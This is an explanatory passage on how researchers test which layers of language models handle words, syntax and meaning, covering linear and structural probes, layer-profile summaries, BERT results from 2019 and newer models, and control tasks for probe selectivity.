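# Testing which layers of a language model handle which level of language: probes, attention metrics and causal interventions combined

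## What a claim about layers says, and why three kinds of evidence are used

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, usually to the next word given the words before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers.

Many researchers think that different layers handle different levels of language, with early layers dealing with words and grammar and later layers with meaning or the text as a whole. A layer claim is a statement that a given range of layers handles a given level of language. Researchers test layer claims in three ways. They train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a linguistic property from the values the model computes at each layer. They compute statistics of each layer's attention, the mechanism that moves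 information between words. They also intervene by changing the values at some layer and observing the effect on the output. Researchers answer a different question with each method, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, from a lookup table. This vector, called the input embedding, counts as layer 0. Every later layer updates the vector, and the updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer.

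A layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

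Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, something that layer 2 writes can still be there at layer 20, as long as no layer in between cancels it. So information in the hidden state after layer 5 may have come from an earlier layer rather than from layer 5 itself.

The attention part consists of several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the tokens it can draw on, and mixes information from them in those proportions. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all. In a model that predicts the next token, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the older research, fills in missing words instead, and each token can draw on tokens both before and after it. In both designs, information moves between token positions only through attention, so if the hidden state for one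 word contains information about a different word, a head moved it there.

Linguistic properties differ in linguistic scale, which is the size of the unit they belong to. Grammatical number can belong to a single word, as in the plural "keys". The phrase "the keys to the cabinet" is about keys rather than a cabinet, and that is a property of the whole phrase. Who did what to whom belongs to the sentence, and topic belongs to the whole text. Scale is separate from the distance between words. A verb can agree with a subject right next to it or twenty words back, and the same grammatical rule applies.

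### The pipeline theory

Before neural networks became standard, software for analysing language often ran as a pipeline of separate programs, each working on the output of the one before. In the text "The keys to the cabinet are on the table. The janitor left them there.", a tagger labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun for "keys". A parser then works out the syntax, in which "keys" is the subject of "are" and "to the cabinet" depends on "keys". Semantic role labelling identifies the janitor as the one who left something and "them" as what was left. Finally, coreference resolution links "them" back to the keys.

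Researchers most often test the theory that a transformer's layers follow this same order. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers do. The theory is reasonable because a layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed, and it would be odd to work out what "them" refers to before identifying which words are nouns. But nothing in the architecture forces this order, since the layers all have the same structure, and training rewards good predictions however the model arrives at them.

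The theory makes several predictions, and some could hold while others fail. Part of speech should become available at a shallower layer than syntax, syntax at a shallower layer than semantic roles, and so on. Each property should also appear within a fairly narrow range of layers instead of building up slowly over the whole depth. The first prediction can hold without the second. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order in a Dutch version of BERT, but with the information for each task spread across layers.

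A real pipeline also implies that later steps use the results of earlier ones. If a model uses syntax to work out coreference, damaging its syntactic information at an early layer should impair coreference later on, whereas it should not if the two properties merely appear one after the other. The order in which they appear is not enough to distinguish these cases. The pattern should also recur across models, sizes and languages; otherwise it is specific to BERT.

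Researchers disagree about how much of this is true. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, built a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed. They found regularities stronger than the one with depth, and concluded that layer depth may not be the best way to explain BERT. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) still describes the pipeline as the "emergent consensus" for large language models and reports a partial confirmation. The version it describes puts both syntax and semantics in the deep layers, in that order, whereas the popular summary ("syntax early, meaning late") puts syntax in the early layers.

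A coarser form of the theory replaces the pipeline's steps with three bands of layers. *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2025) assigns words and syntax to the shallow layers, relations within and between sentences to the middle ones, and document-level meaning to the deep ones. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, also use three bands but place most of syntax in the middle one. A result such as "syntax peaks in the middle layers" would therefore support the second version and contradict the first, so a test has to fix in advance which properties belong to which band.

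### What "handles" can mean

Suppose someone claims that layer 5 handles syntax. That could mean at least three things:

- A classifier can read syntactic information out of the hidden states after layer 5. Call this the readout claim.
- Layer 5 gathers the context that syntax needs, because its heads carry information between the words that a syntactic relation connects. This is the gathering claim.
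- The model's output depends on the syntactic information at layer 5, so that changing the information there changes the output. This is the dependence claim.

Probes provide evidence about the readout claim, attention metrics about the gathering claim, and interventions about the dependence claim. All three methods are needed because each claim can be true while the others are false.

Readout without dependence is the best-known case. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A recent example in language models involves sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the person leaving is John even though Mary is the nearer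 noun. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 24 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. When the model had to choose between two paraphrases, it chose correctly for 14 of the 24, while a linear probe on its hidden states got all 24 right. This suggests that the model held information that its answers did not reflect. The sample is tiny, and the probe's score is inflated because it is the best over all layers and several choices of token, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

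The opposite failure is also possible. A linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly in the hidden state, even though later layers, which are nonlinear, use it.

The gathering claim needs its own evidence because neither a probe nor an intervention on a hidden state shows how the information got there. If a probe finds syntax at layer 5, the heads of layer 5 may have just copied it from other tokens, or the residual stream may have carried it up from layer 2. Attention weights provide only limited evidence about this. A weight gives the share that a token receives in a head's mix, but it doesn't show what the head copied from that token or whether any later layer used the copy. Millière and Buckner call attention patterns on their own "thoroughly insufficient" for strong conclusions about how information flows through a network.

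Dependence is probably closest to what people mean by "handles". It is still not an exact match, because the output can depend on the hidden state after layer 5 even if layer 5 left that state unchanged.

Philosophers of mind have drawn some of the same distinctions. On the account Millière and Buckner adopt, a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Ordinary probing gives evidence only for the first condition. The third has a practical implication. If a model makes a grammatical mistake because its internal record of the grammar is wrong, correcting the record should correct the mistake.

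### An example: "The keys to the cabinet are"

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case because it has a clear right answer, and a nearby noun can suggest the wrong one. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet", which is singular. Linguists call a misleading noun like this an attractor. The behavioural test is to give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Millière recounts that Linzen and colleagues ran tests like this in 2016 on a recurrent network, an older design that processes words one at a time. With four attractors between the subject and the verb, it did much worse than chance. BERT, a transformer, later proved nearly perfect on the same task, with no noticeable decline as attractors were added. Transformers therefore have some way of getting agreement right,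 and one can ask which layers are responsible.

In a model that predicts the next token, the choice between "are" and "is" comes from the hidden state of the last token, "cabinet", which is singular. The information that the subject is plural has to reach that position from "keys", three positions back if every word is one token.

To test the readout claim, a researcher would collect many such phrases, take the hidden state of the last token at each layer, and train a probe to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. On "cabinet", the probe should do badly at layer 0 and improve once information about the subject's number has reached that token. A probe on "keys" would succeed at almost any layer, because the plural is part of the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflectional features such as plural and past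 tense. In English, accuracy stayed around 0.9 or higher throughout the layers, which is too flat to support a claim about any particular layer.

For the gathering claim, the researcher would look for a layer whose heads put a lot of weight on "keys" when they update "cabinet". One summary statistic is attention distance, the average number of positions between a token and the tokens it attends to. It would be 3 for a head that put all its weight on "keys" and 0 for a head that kept all its weight on "cabinet".

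Testing the dependence claim requires a second input that differs only in the property at issue. Here it is "The key to the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "is". The researcher runs the model on both phrases, copies the hidden state of "cabinet" at layer 5 from the singular run into the plural run, and computes the remaining layers. If the preference changes from "are" to "is", the output depended on something in that hidden state that differs between the two runs, probably the number of the subject.

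Experiments along these lines suggest that a model can apply a single rule of syntax in stages across many layers, so naming one layer is not enough. In BERT, as Millière reports, Hao and Linzen (2023) found that the number information behind verb agreement was concentrated at the subject in early layers, spread over several tokens in the middle layers, and concentrated at the verb in later ones. Marks and colleagues (2024) traced agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Its early layers detect the number of the main subject. Other components detect the start of a distracting phrase or clause and move the subject's number to the end of it, and the final layers use that number to promote the matching verb form. The early layers could still be called "syntactic", but the label would describe only one stage of the rule.

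### From probes to interventions

Probes were the first of the three kinds of evidence to be used. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, reports that language researchers were publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, mostly in recurrent networks. Many of the early papers found local features in the lower layers, as similar work on image networks had. Researchers later began to doubt the method because, in some badly controlled experiments, probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

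Attention maps had a similar history. They seemed to offer a ready-made way to see how a transformer works, and in 2019 researchers found BERT heads whose attention weights corresponded to syntactic relations. Several critiques of attention as an explanation appeared the same year.

Researchers turned to interventions partly in response to both sets of doubts, although the idea was not new. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe for grammatical number on a recurrent network. When the network was making agreement errors, they shifted its activations towards the correct number and found that its accuracy improved. Over the next few years, more researchers working on transformers began erasing a property from the hidden states or copying activations from one run into another. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Strictly, the term covers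 only research into causal mechanisms, but Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many authors now apply it to any inspection of a model's insides, so a study described this way may not include an intervention.

All three methods require access that only the holder of a model's weights has. A probe needs hidden states, an attention metric needs attention weights, and an intervention has to write new values into the model during a run. Companies that sell access to closed models do not normally offer this, and OpenAI has not published how many attention heads GPT-4 has. A company can still study its own model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, cites Anthropic's work tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders cannot rerun that experiment. The evidence on layer claims therefore comes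 from open families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia, and often from their smaller members. Li and Subramani tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and Lu and colleagues up to 14 billion, though Zhang and colleagues went up to 70 billion.

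## Training a probe at every layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer and plot accuracy against layer number. Most of the evidence for the pipeline theory comes from these plots, called layer profiles.

### From labelled text to a layer profile

Training a probe starts with text in which a person or a program has already marked the property. For grammatical number, every noun would be labeled "singular" or "plural". Li and Subramani took their labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts in many languages. Researchers seldom have to label text themselves. *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* brings together more than 200 datasets for probing word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse.

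The researcher then runs each sentence through the model and saves the hidden states at every layer. The model's weights stay frozen. If training could change them, the model might learn the property during the experiment, and a good score would not be evidence about the original model.

Since a word can consist of several tokens, the researcher needs a rule for getting one vector per word. Li and Subramani use the hidden state of the last token. This makes sense for a model that predicts the next token, because if a word is split into "ling", "u" and "istics", only the hidden state at "istics" can contain information from all three. Averaging the tokens' hidden states is a common alternative. For phrases, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, 2019) concatenate four vectors: the hidden states of the first and last tokens, their element-by-element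 product, and their difference. For properties of a whole sentence, they use the hidden state of the special marker at the start of BERT's input. This would not work in a next-token model, because the hidden state at the first position cannot contain information from later tokens.

*Where meaning lives* (2026), which covers ten models from BERT to the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, reports that the apparent location of a property can depend on how the researcher extracts the word vectors.

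Finally, the researcher trains one probe per layer on part of the data and measures each probe's accuracy on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B needs 33 probes, one for the input embedding and one for each of its 32 layers. To compare models of different depths, researchers often divide the layer number by the total number of layers, so that layer 6 of 12 is compared with layer 16 of 32.

### Linear probes

Most probes are linear. For each possible label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and predicts the label with the highest sum. A hidden state in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has 768 numbers, so a probe for singular versus plural has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights.

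One way to find the weights is logistic regression, which turns the sums into probabilities:

P(label c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Here h is the hidden state, w_c is the list of weights for label c, b_c is a constant for that label, and the sum in the denominator runs over all labels. If w_c · h + b_c is 2 for "plural" and 0 for "singular", the probability of "plural" is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights step by step to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

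Li and Subramani used ridge regression instead, which gives the weights in a single calculation:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X has one row for each training word, containing the word's hidden state. Y also has one row per word, with a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 everywhere else. I is the identity matrix. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value keeps the weights smaller, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Using a formula instead of a training loop is convenient with 25 models that have dozens of layers each.

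A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate step. Li and Subramani also trained one with 64 intermediate units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. Such a probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also memorise its training examples more easily. Researchers check for memorisation with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.

### The structural probe

A classifier works well for part of speech because every word has one label. A syntactic tree is harder to handle because it consists of links between words. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe for syntactic trees, which tests whether the distances between hidden states match the distances between words in the tree.

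The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" links directly to "are", so their tree distance is 1, although they are four positions apart. "Cabinet" is next to "are", but the path between them goes through "to" and "keys", so their tree distance is 3. Sentences like this are informative because someone who guessed tree distance from word order would get both pairs wrong.

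Hidden states contain much besides syntax, so their raw distances are not expected to match the tree. The structural probe therefore first multiplies each hidden state by a matrix B, which it learns. As Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, give the formula, the distance between words i and j is

d_B(h_i, h_j) = ‖B h_i − B h_j‖

which is the ordinary straight-line distance after multiplication by B (some versions use its square). Training looks for the B that makes these distances as close as possible to the true tree distances Δ_ij. For a sentence of n words, it minimises

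(1/n²) Σ |Δ_ij − d_B(h_i, h_j)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. The same B has to work for every sentence, so the probe cannot simply store the tree of each one.

The researcher recovers a tree from the predicted distances with a standard minimum spanning tree algorithm, which links all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible. The score is the proportion of links in the reference tree that also appear in the recovered one. It ignores each link's direction and grammatical label, so a probe can score well without distinguishing a subject from an object.

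### Summarising a profile in one number

Claims about where a model handles a task usually name a layer or a range of layers, so researchers reduce each accuracy profile to a number. The easiest choice is the peak layer, where accuracy is highest, but even an almost flat profile has a peak. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* also points out that a peak for a task such as part-of-speech tagging doesn't show how specialisation develops across the layers.

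In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used two other summaries. Both rely on a probe that reads a mixture of layers instead of a single one. For word i, the mixture of layers 0 to ℓ is

m_i = γ (w_0 h_i⁰ + w_1 h_i¹ + … + w_ℓ h_iˡ)

The weights w are positive and sum to 1, and γ scales the whole mixture. Training sets w and γ along with the probe's other parameters.

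The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer counts in a single probe that mixes all the layers. Suppose a model has layers 0 to 3 and training gives them weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. However, each weight multiplies a hidden state, and hidden states differ greatly in magnitude. Li and Subramani found activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A layer with values that large could dominate the mixture even with a small weight.

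The expected layer requires a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. Writing S(ℓ) for the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to ℓ, the formula is

expected layer = Σ ℓ × [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]

where L is the last layer and the sum runs from 1 to L. Here is an invented example for a model with three layers above the embedding:

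| Layer | Cumulative score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The expected layer is 0.46 / 0.32, or about 1.44. The peak layer would be 3, even though layer 3 adds almost nothing.

The average leaves out the score at layer 0, so an expected layer means little unless the total gain is also reported. A second invented task has scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92 at layers 0 to 3. All of the gain comes at layer 3, so the expected layer is 3. This makes the task seem to belong to the top of the model, although the probe already scored 0.90 on the input embedding and the later layers added only 0.02.

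Cumulative scores also don't show whether later layers lose information. The probe can give a layer newly added to the mixture a weight close to zero, so the score should never fall, apart from noise. The expected layer can therefore show where information becomes available, but seeing whether that information fades later requires a separate probe for each layer.

Both summaries are averages, so they do not show how the contributions are spread across layers. An expected layer of 6 could mean that all the gain comes at layer 6, or that half comes at layer 1 and half at layer 11. The pipeline theory predicts a narrow range, so Tenney and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the weights and gains depart from an even spread over all layers. This divergence is zero when every layer contributes equally and grows as the contributions concentrate on fewer layers.

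### The 2019 results on BERT

Tenney and colleagues probed BERT on eight tasks, including part of speech, syntactic parsing, named entities (deciding whether a name refers to a person, a place or an organisation), semantic roles and coreference. They framed every task as labelling one or two stretches of text, such as "keys" for part of speech, or "left" and "the janitor" for a semantic role. They could then use the same probe design for every task, so differences in classifier power cannot explain the order of the tasks.

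The tasks followed the order of a classical pipeline, with named entities between parsing and semantic roles. This is the main evidence for the pipeline theory's prediction about order. The results gave less support to its prediction that each property occupies a narrow range of layers. Syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers, but semantic tasks were spread over most of the network.

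The order is also an average over many sentences, and single sentences can depart from a strict pipeline, in which each step finishes before the next begins. Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions layer by layer for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Their conference poster shows that by layer 2 or 3 the predictions had settled on "toronto" as the thing smoked, a semantic role. The entity label changed from a place to an organisation, here a sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a date. Its part of speech changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and its entity label changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5, so two levels of analysis changed at nearly the same depth.

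Jawahar and colleagues tested BERT-base in the same year with ten sentence-level tasks, which they sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic. They trained a separate probe on each of the 12 layers. These are their accuracies, in per cent:

| What the probe predicts | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Accuracy there | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
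| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 24.9 | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether word order is disturbed | syntactic | 50.3 | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
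| Whether a noun or verb is a random replacement | semantic | 49.9 | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that surface information is at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their figures support the claim about surface information well. Scores on the two surface tasks peak at layers 3 and 4, before any of the others, and then fall by 20 points or more. The boundary between syntax and semantics is much less clear. The best layer averages 7.3 for the syntactic tasks and 8.6 for the semantic ones, and the two groups overlap.

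The difference also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Jawahar and colleagues counted tense and the number of the subject and object as semantic, but these are grammatical features that many linguists would put with syntax. Moving them there keeps the syntactic average at 7.3 but raises the semantic average to 10.5, which more than doubles the gap, though only two semantic tasks then remain. The data fit quite different views of how far apart syntax and semantics are in BERT.

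Some of the peaks are very small. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 per cent from layer 5 to layer 12. Even with a test set of 10,000 sentences, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the differences are too small to single out layer 9 as the layer that handles tense. The results do support the weaker claim that probe accuracy on tense is close to its maximum from layer 5 onwards.

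Jawahar and colleagues also ran the probes on a copy of BERT with random weights, to see how accurate a probe can be when the model is untrained. Training the model raises the probe's accuracy on tree depth at layer 6 by only 13 points. By layer 12, it lowers accuracy on sentence length by 21 points.

Jawahar and colleagues grouped phrase vectors by similarity, without using labels, then checked how well the groups matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 8 and stayed below 0.2 after that. Phrase type therefore seems to shape the hidden states most in the lowest layers. This doesn't mean that probe accuracy would fall in the same way, because a trained probe can still easily pick out a property that is no longer the main thing making vectors similar.

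For their remaining test, on subject-verb agreement, they hid the verb and trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the representation at the verb's position, whether the verb should be singular or plural. Without attractors, accuracy was 90.9 per cent at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7 per cent at layer 8. With one attractor, it was 40.4 per cent at layer 1 and 75.7 per cent at layer 8. With four attractors, and an average of 13 words between subject and verb, it rose from 20 per cent at layer 1 to 48.9 per cent at layer 9. Jawahar and colleagues took this to mean that harder cases need deeper layers.

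That may be right, but scores this low also reflect how the probe works. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so a score of 20 per cent means that the probe is relying on the wrong nouns. BERT itself is nearly perfect on such sentences, and it predicts the missing verb from the final hidden state at the same position. The subject's number must therefore be available there in some form, yet the probe at layer 12 reaches only 46.4 per cent with four attractors. Perhaps its training sentences contained so few attractors that relying on the nearest noun usually gave the right answer.

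Niu and colleagues re-examined both 2019 studies and concluded that the separation they reported "lacks conclusive empirical support". That seems fair for syntax and semantics in the data of Jawahar and colleagues, but too harsh for their surface tasks, where the rise and fall are large.

### Newer models and other languages

The 2019 results may not carry over to current models, most of which are far larger than BERT-base (110 million parameters) and predict the next token. Li and Subramani probed both BERT and newer models in six languages: English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They probed for inflection and for the lexeme, or dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked".

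In English, the linear probe's accuracy for the lexeme starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and falls with depth in every family of models. The fall is steepest in BERT and similar models and gentlest in next-token models with more than 5 billion parameters. In Turkish, accuracy for the lexeme drops from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it stays between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers. Accuracy for inflection stays flat with depth in English and the other languages. It is above 0.9 at most depths everywhere except in Turkish, where it is between 0.8 and 0.9.

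Li and Subramani suggest that deeper layers represent less of the current word's identity but keep the grammatical features, which constrain what form the words can take. They also say that deeper layers encode the lexeme less linearly. Their nonlinear probe gives only limited support for this, since it did just slightly better than the linear one at most depths. If the information had merely become nonlinear, the nonlinear probe should have had a larger advantage, although with 64 intermediate units it may be too small to recover the information.

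Task difficulty is another possible explanation, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. There are far more lexemes than inflections, and most of the errors involve rare words. As hidden states mix in more context, a probe choosing among thousands of lexemes could lose more accuracy than one choosing between singular and plural, even if both kinds of information faded equally. Turkish has many rare word forms because it builds words from long chains of endings, which may partly explain why it has the steepest drop.

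The results partly support the pipeline theory. Probe accuracy for word identity peaks in the early layers, which agrees with Jawahar and colleagues' finding on surface tasks and extends it to newer models and more languages. But inflection is readable at almost every layer, whereas the theory predicts a narrow range. The residual stream would explain this, since it preserves what earlier layers wrote. When Li and Subramani probed the output of the attention heads instead, accuracy for the lexeme in the middle layers was only about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 in the residual stream. This suggests that much of what a probe finds at a middle layer does not come from that layer's attention.

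An earlier version of the study also probed the tasks of the classical pipeline, but the version published in July 2026 probes only two properties, both of single words. It therefore cannot show whether syntax comes before semantic roles or coreference in newer models such as Llama or Qwen.

Li and Subramani summarise a 2024 study in which He and colleagues probed GPT-2, an older next-token model, with minimal pairs, meaning sentences that differ only in the property under test. GPT-2 captured syntactic structure within the first third of its layers, which fits the popular summary that puts syntax early. In BERT-base, Jawahar and colleagues' syntactic tasks peaked later, at layers 6 to 9 of 12. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so the comparison cannot show that reading from left to right moves syntax to earlier layers.

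### Small and large syntactic structures

A model could build the larger and smaller parts of a syntactic tree in different layers, whereas the pipeline theory treats syntax as a single step. Someya and colleagues investigated this possibility by combining the structural probe with the expected layer. They divided each tree into a large structure, which links the main verb to the words that directly depend on it, and small structures inside the individual phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir", the large structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". The small ones link "The" to "concert", and "a" and "major" to "stir".

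A model could build the phrases first and then connect them, set up the overall frame first and fill in the phrases later, or do both at the same time. To find out which happens, Someya and colleagues took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, labelled them with an automatic parser, and trained structural probes on cumulative mixtures of layers. They computed a score, and from it an expected layer, for each type of structure rather than scoring whole trees.

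In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the large structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence patterns tested. Subjects, objects and prepositional phrases came earlier. BERT therefore seems to build syntax from the bottom up, handling local phrases before the frame of the clause. This supports the pipeline theory's idea that larger units come later, and does so in finer detail than Tenney and colleagues could test.

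Distance may explain some of the result. The links inside a phrase tend to be short, while a verb can be far from its object. In the example, the small links span 1.3 positions on average and the large ones span 2. If BERT connects nearby words in earlier layers than distant ones, phrases would appear before clauses even if size had no effect. Comparing small and large structures with links of equal length would test whether size matters apart from distance.

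Someya and colleagues also tested whether these profiles were related to the model's behaviour. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. BERT-base was right in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. Comparing successes with failures, they found that success was related to the layer at which the large structure appeared, even when the final tree was correct. They suggest that there is an optimal time to put the clause together.

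If this held up, it would give some support to the pipeline theory's strongest prediction, that later processing uses the results of earlier processing. The evidence is thin so far. There were only 16 failures for one model and 17 for the other, and the error bars reflect five training runs of the probe rather than variation between sentences. One of the failures shown is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", where both nouns are plural, so a misleading noun cannot have caused the mistake. The relation is also only a correlation, so something else about these sentences could both delay the large structure and lead BERT to the wrong verb.

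## What probe accuracy does and does not show

If a probe at layer 5 gets the part of speech right for 97 per cent of words, that score depends partly on the hidden states at layer 5, but also on how much the probe can memorise, how many training examples it had and how hard the test words are. Each of the last three can change how accuracy varies across layers. Researchers have devised checks for most of them, but several of these checks have drawn objections.

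### Control tasks

Most English words have one usual part of speech. A probe that can identify each word could therefore memorise that "keys" is a noun and "the" a determiner, and score well even if the model encoded no grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise.

In one control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task. If "keys" gets the label "adverb", it keeps that label in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

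Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. At layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 intermediate units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Reducing it to 10 intermediate units raised its selectivity to 16.6, and it scored 97.2 on the real task.

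Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. These are the linear probe's results, in per cent:

| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the best accuracy, but layer 2 has the best selectivity (96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4, compared with 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for layer 1). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is slightly more accurate at layer 1 because it can recognise individual words more easily there. If so, layer 1 may not represent part of speech any better than layer 2.

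Layer 2 has higher selectivity only because accuracy on the control task drops by 6 points, so this doesn't show that it represents the property better. The drop means that the layer's hidden states carry less information about which word they belong to. Li and Subramani found that this information fades with depth in every family of models they tested in English. Selectivity will therefore tend to rise with depth even when probe accuracy for the property stays flat. A selectivity profile is hard to interpret unless probe accuracy and control accuracy are plotted too.

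Others object to the control task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that its best possible solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain nothing about the random labels. That doubt seems right, since each label depends only on the word, so a hidden state that identifies the word also determines the label.

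Control tasks remain a standard baseline, but they rule out only one shortcut, memorising words, and other shortcuts need other controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design controls for a probe. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether copying a hidden state from one run into another will succeed. Copying works more often for hidden states from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All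 50 main probes beat the second control, so they must detect something besides position. For subject-verb agreement, a suitable control would check for the shortcut of using the nearest noun's number.

### Untrained models

Another check is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, as Jawahar and colleagues did with BERT. The scores can be surprisingly high. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but randomized all the weights above them. The last column below shows the random layer 1's gain over the embeddings divided by the trained layer 1's gain over them.

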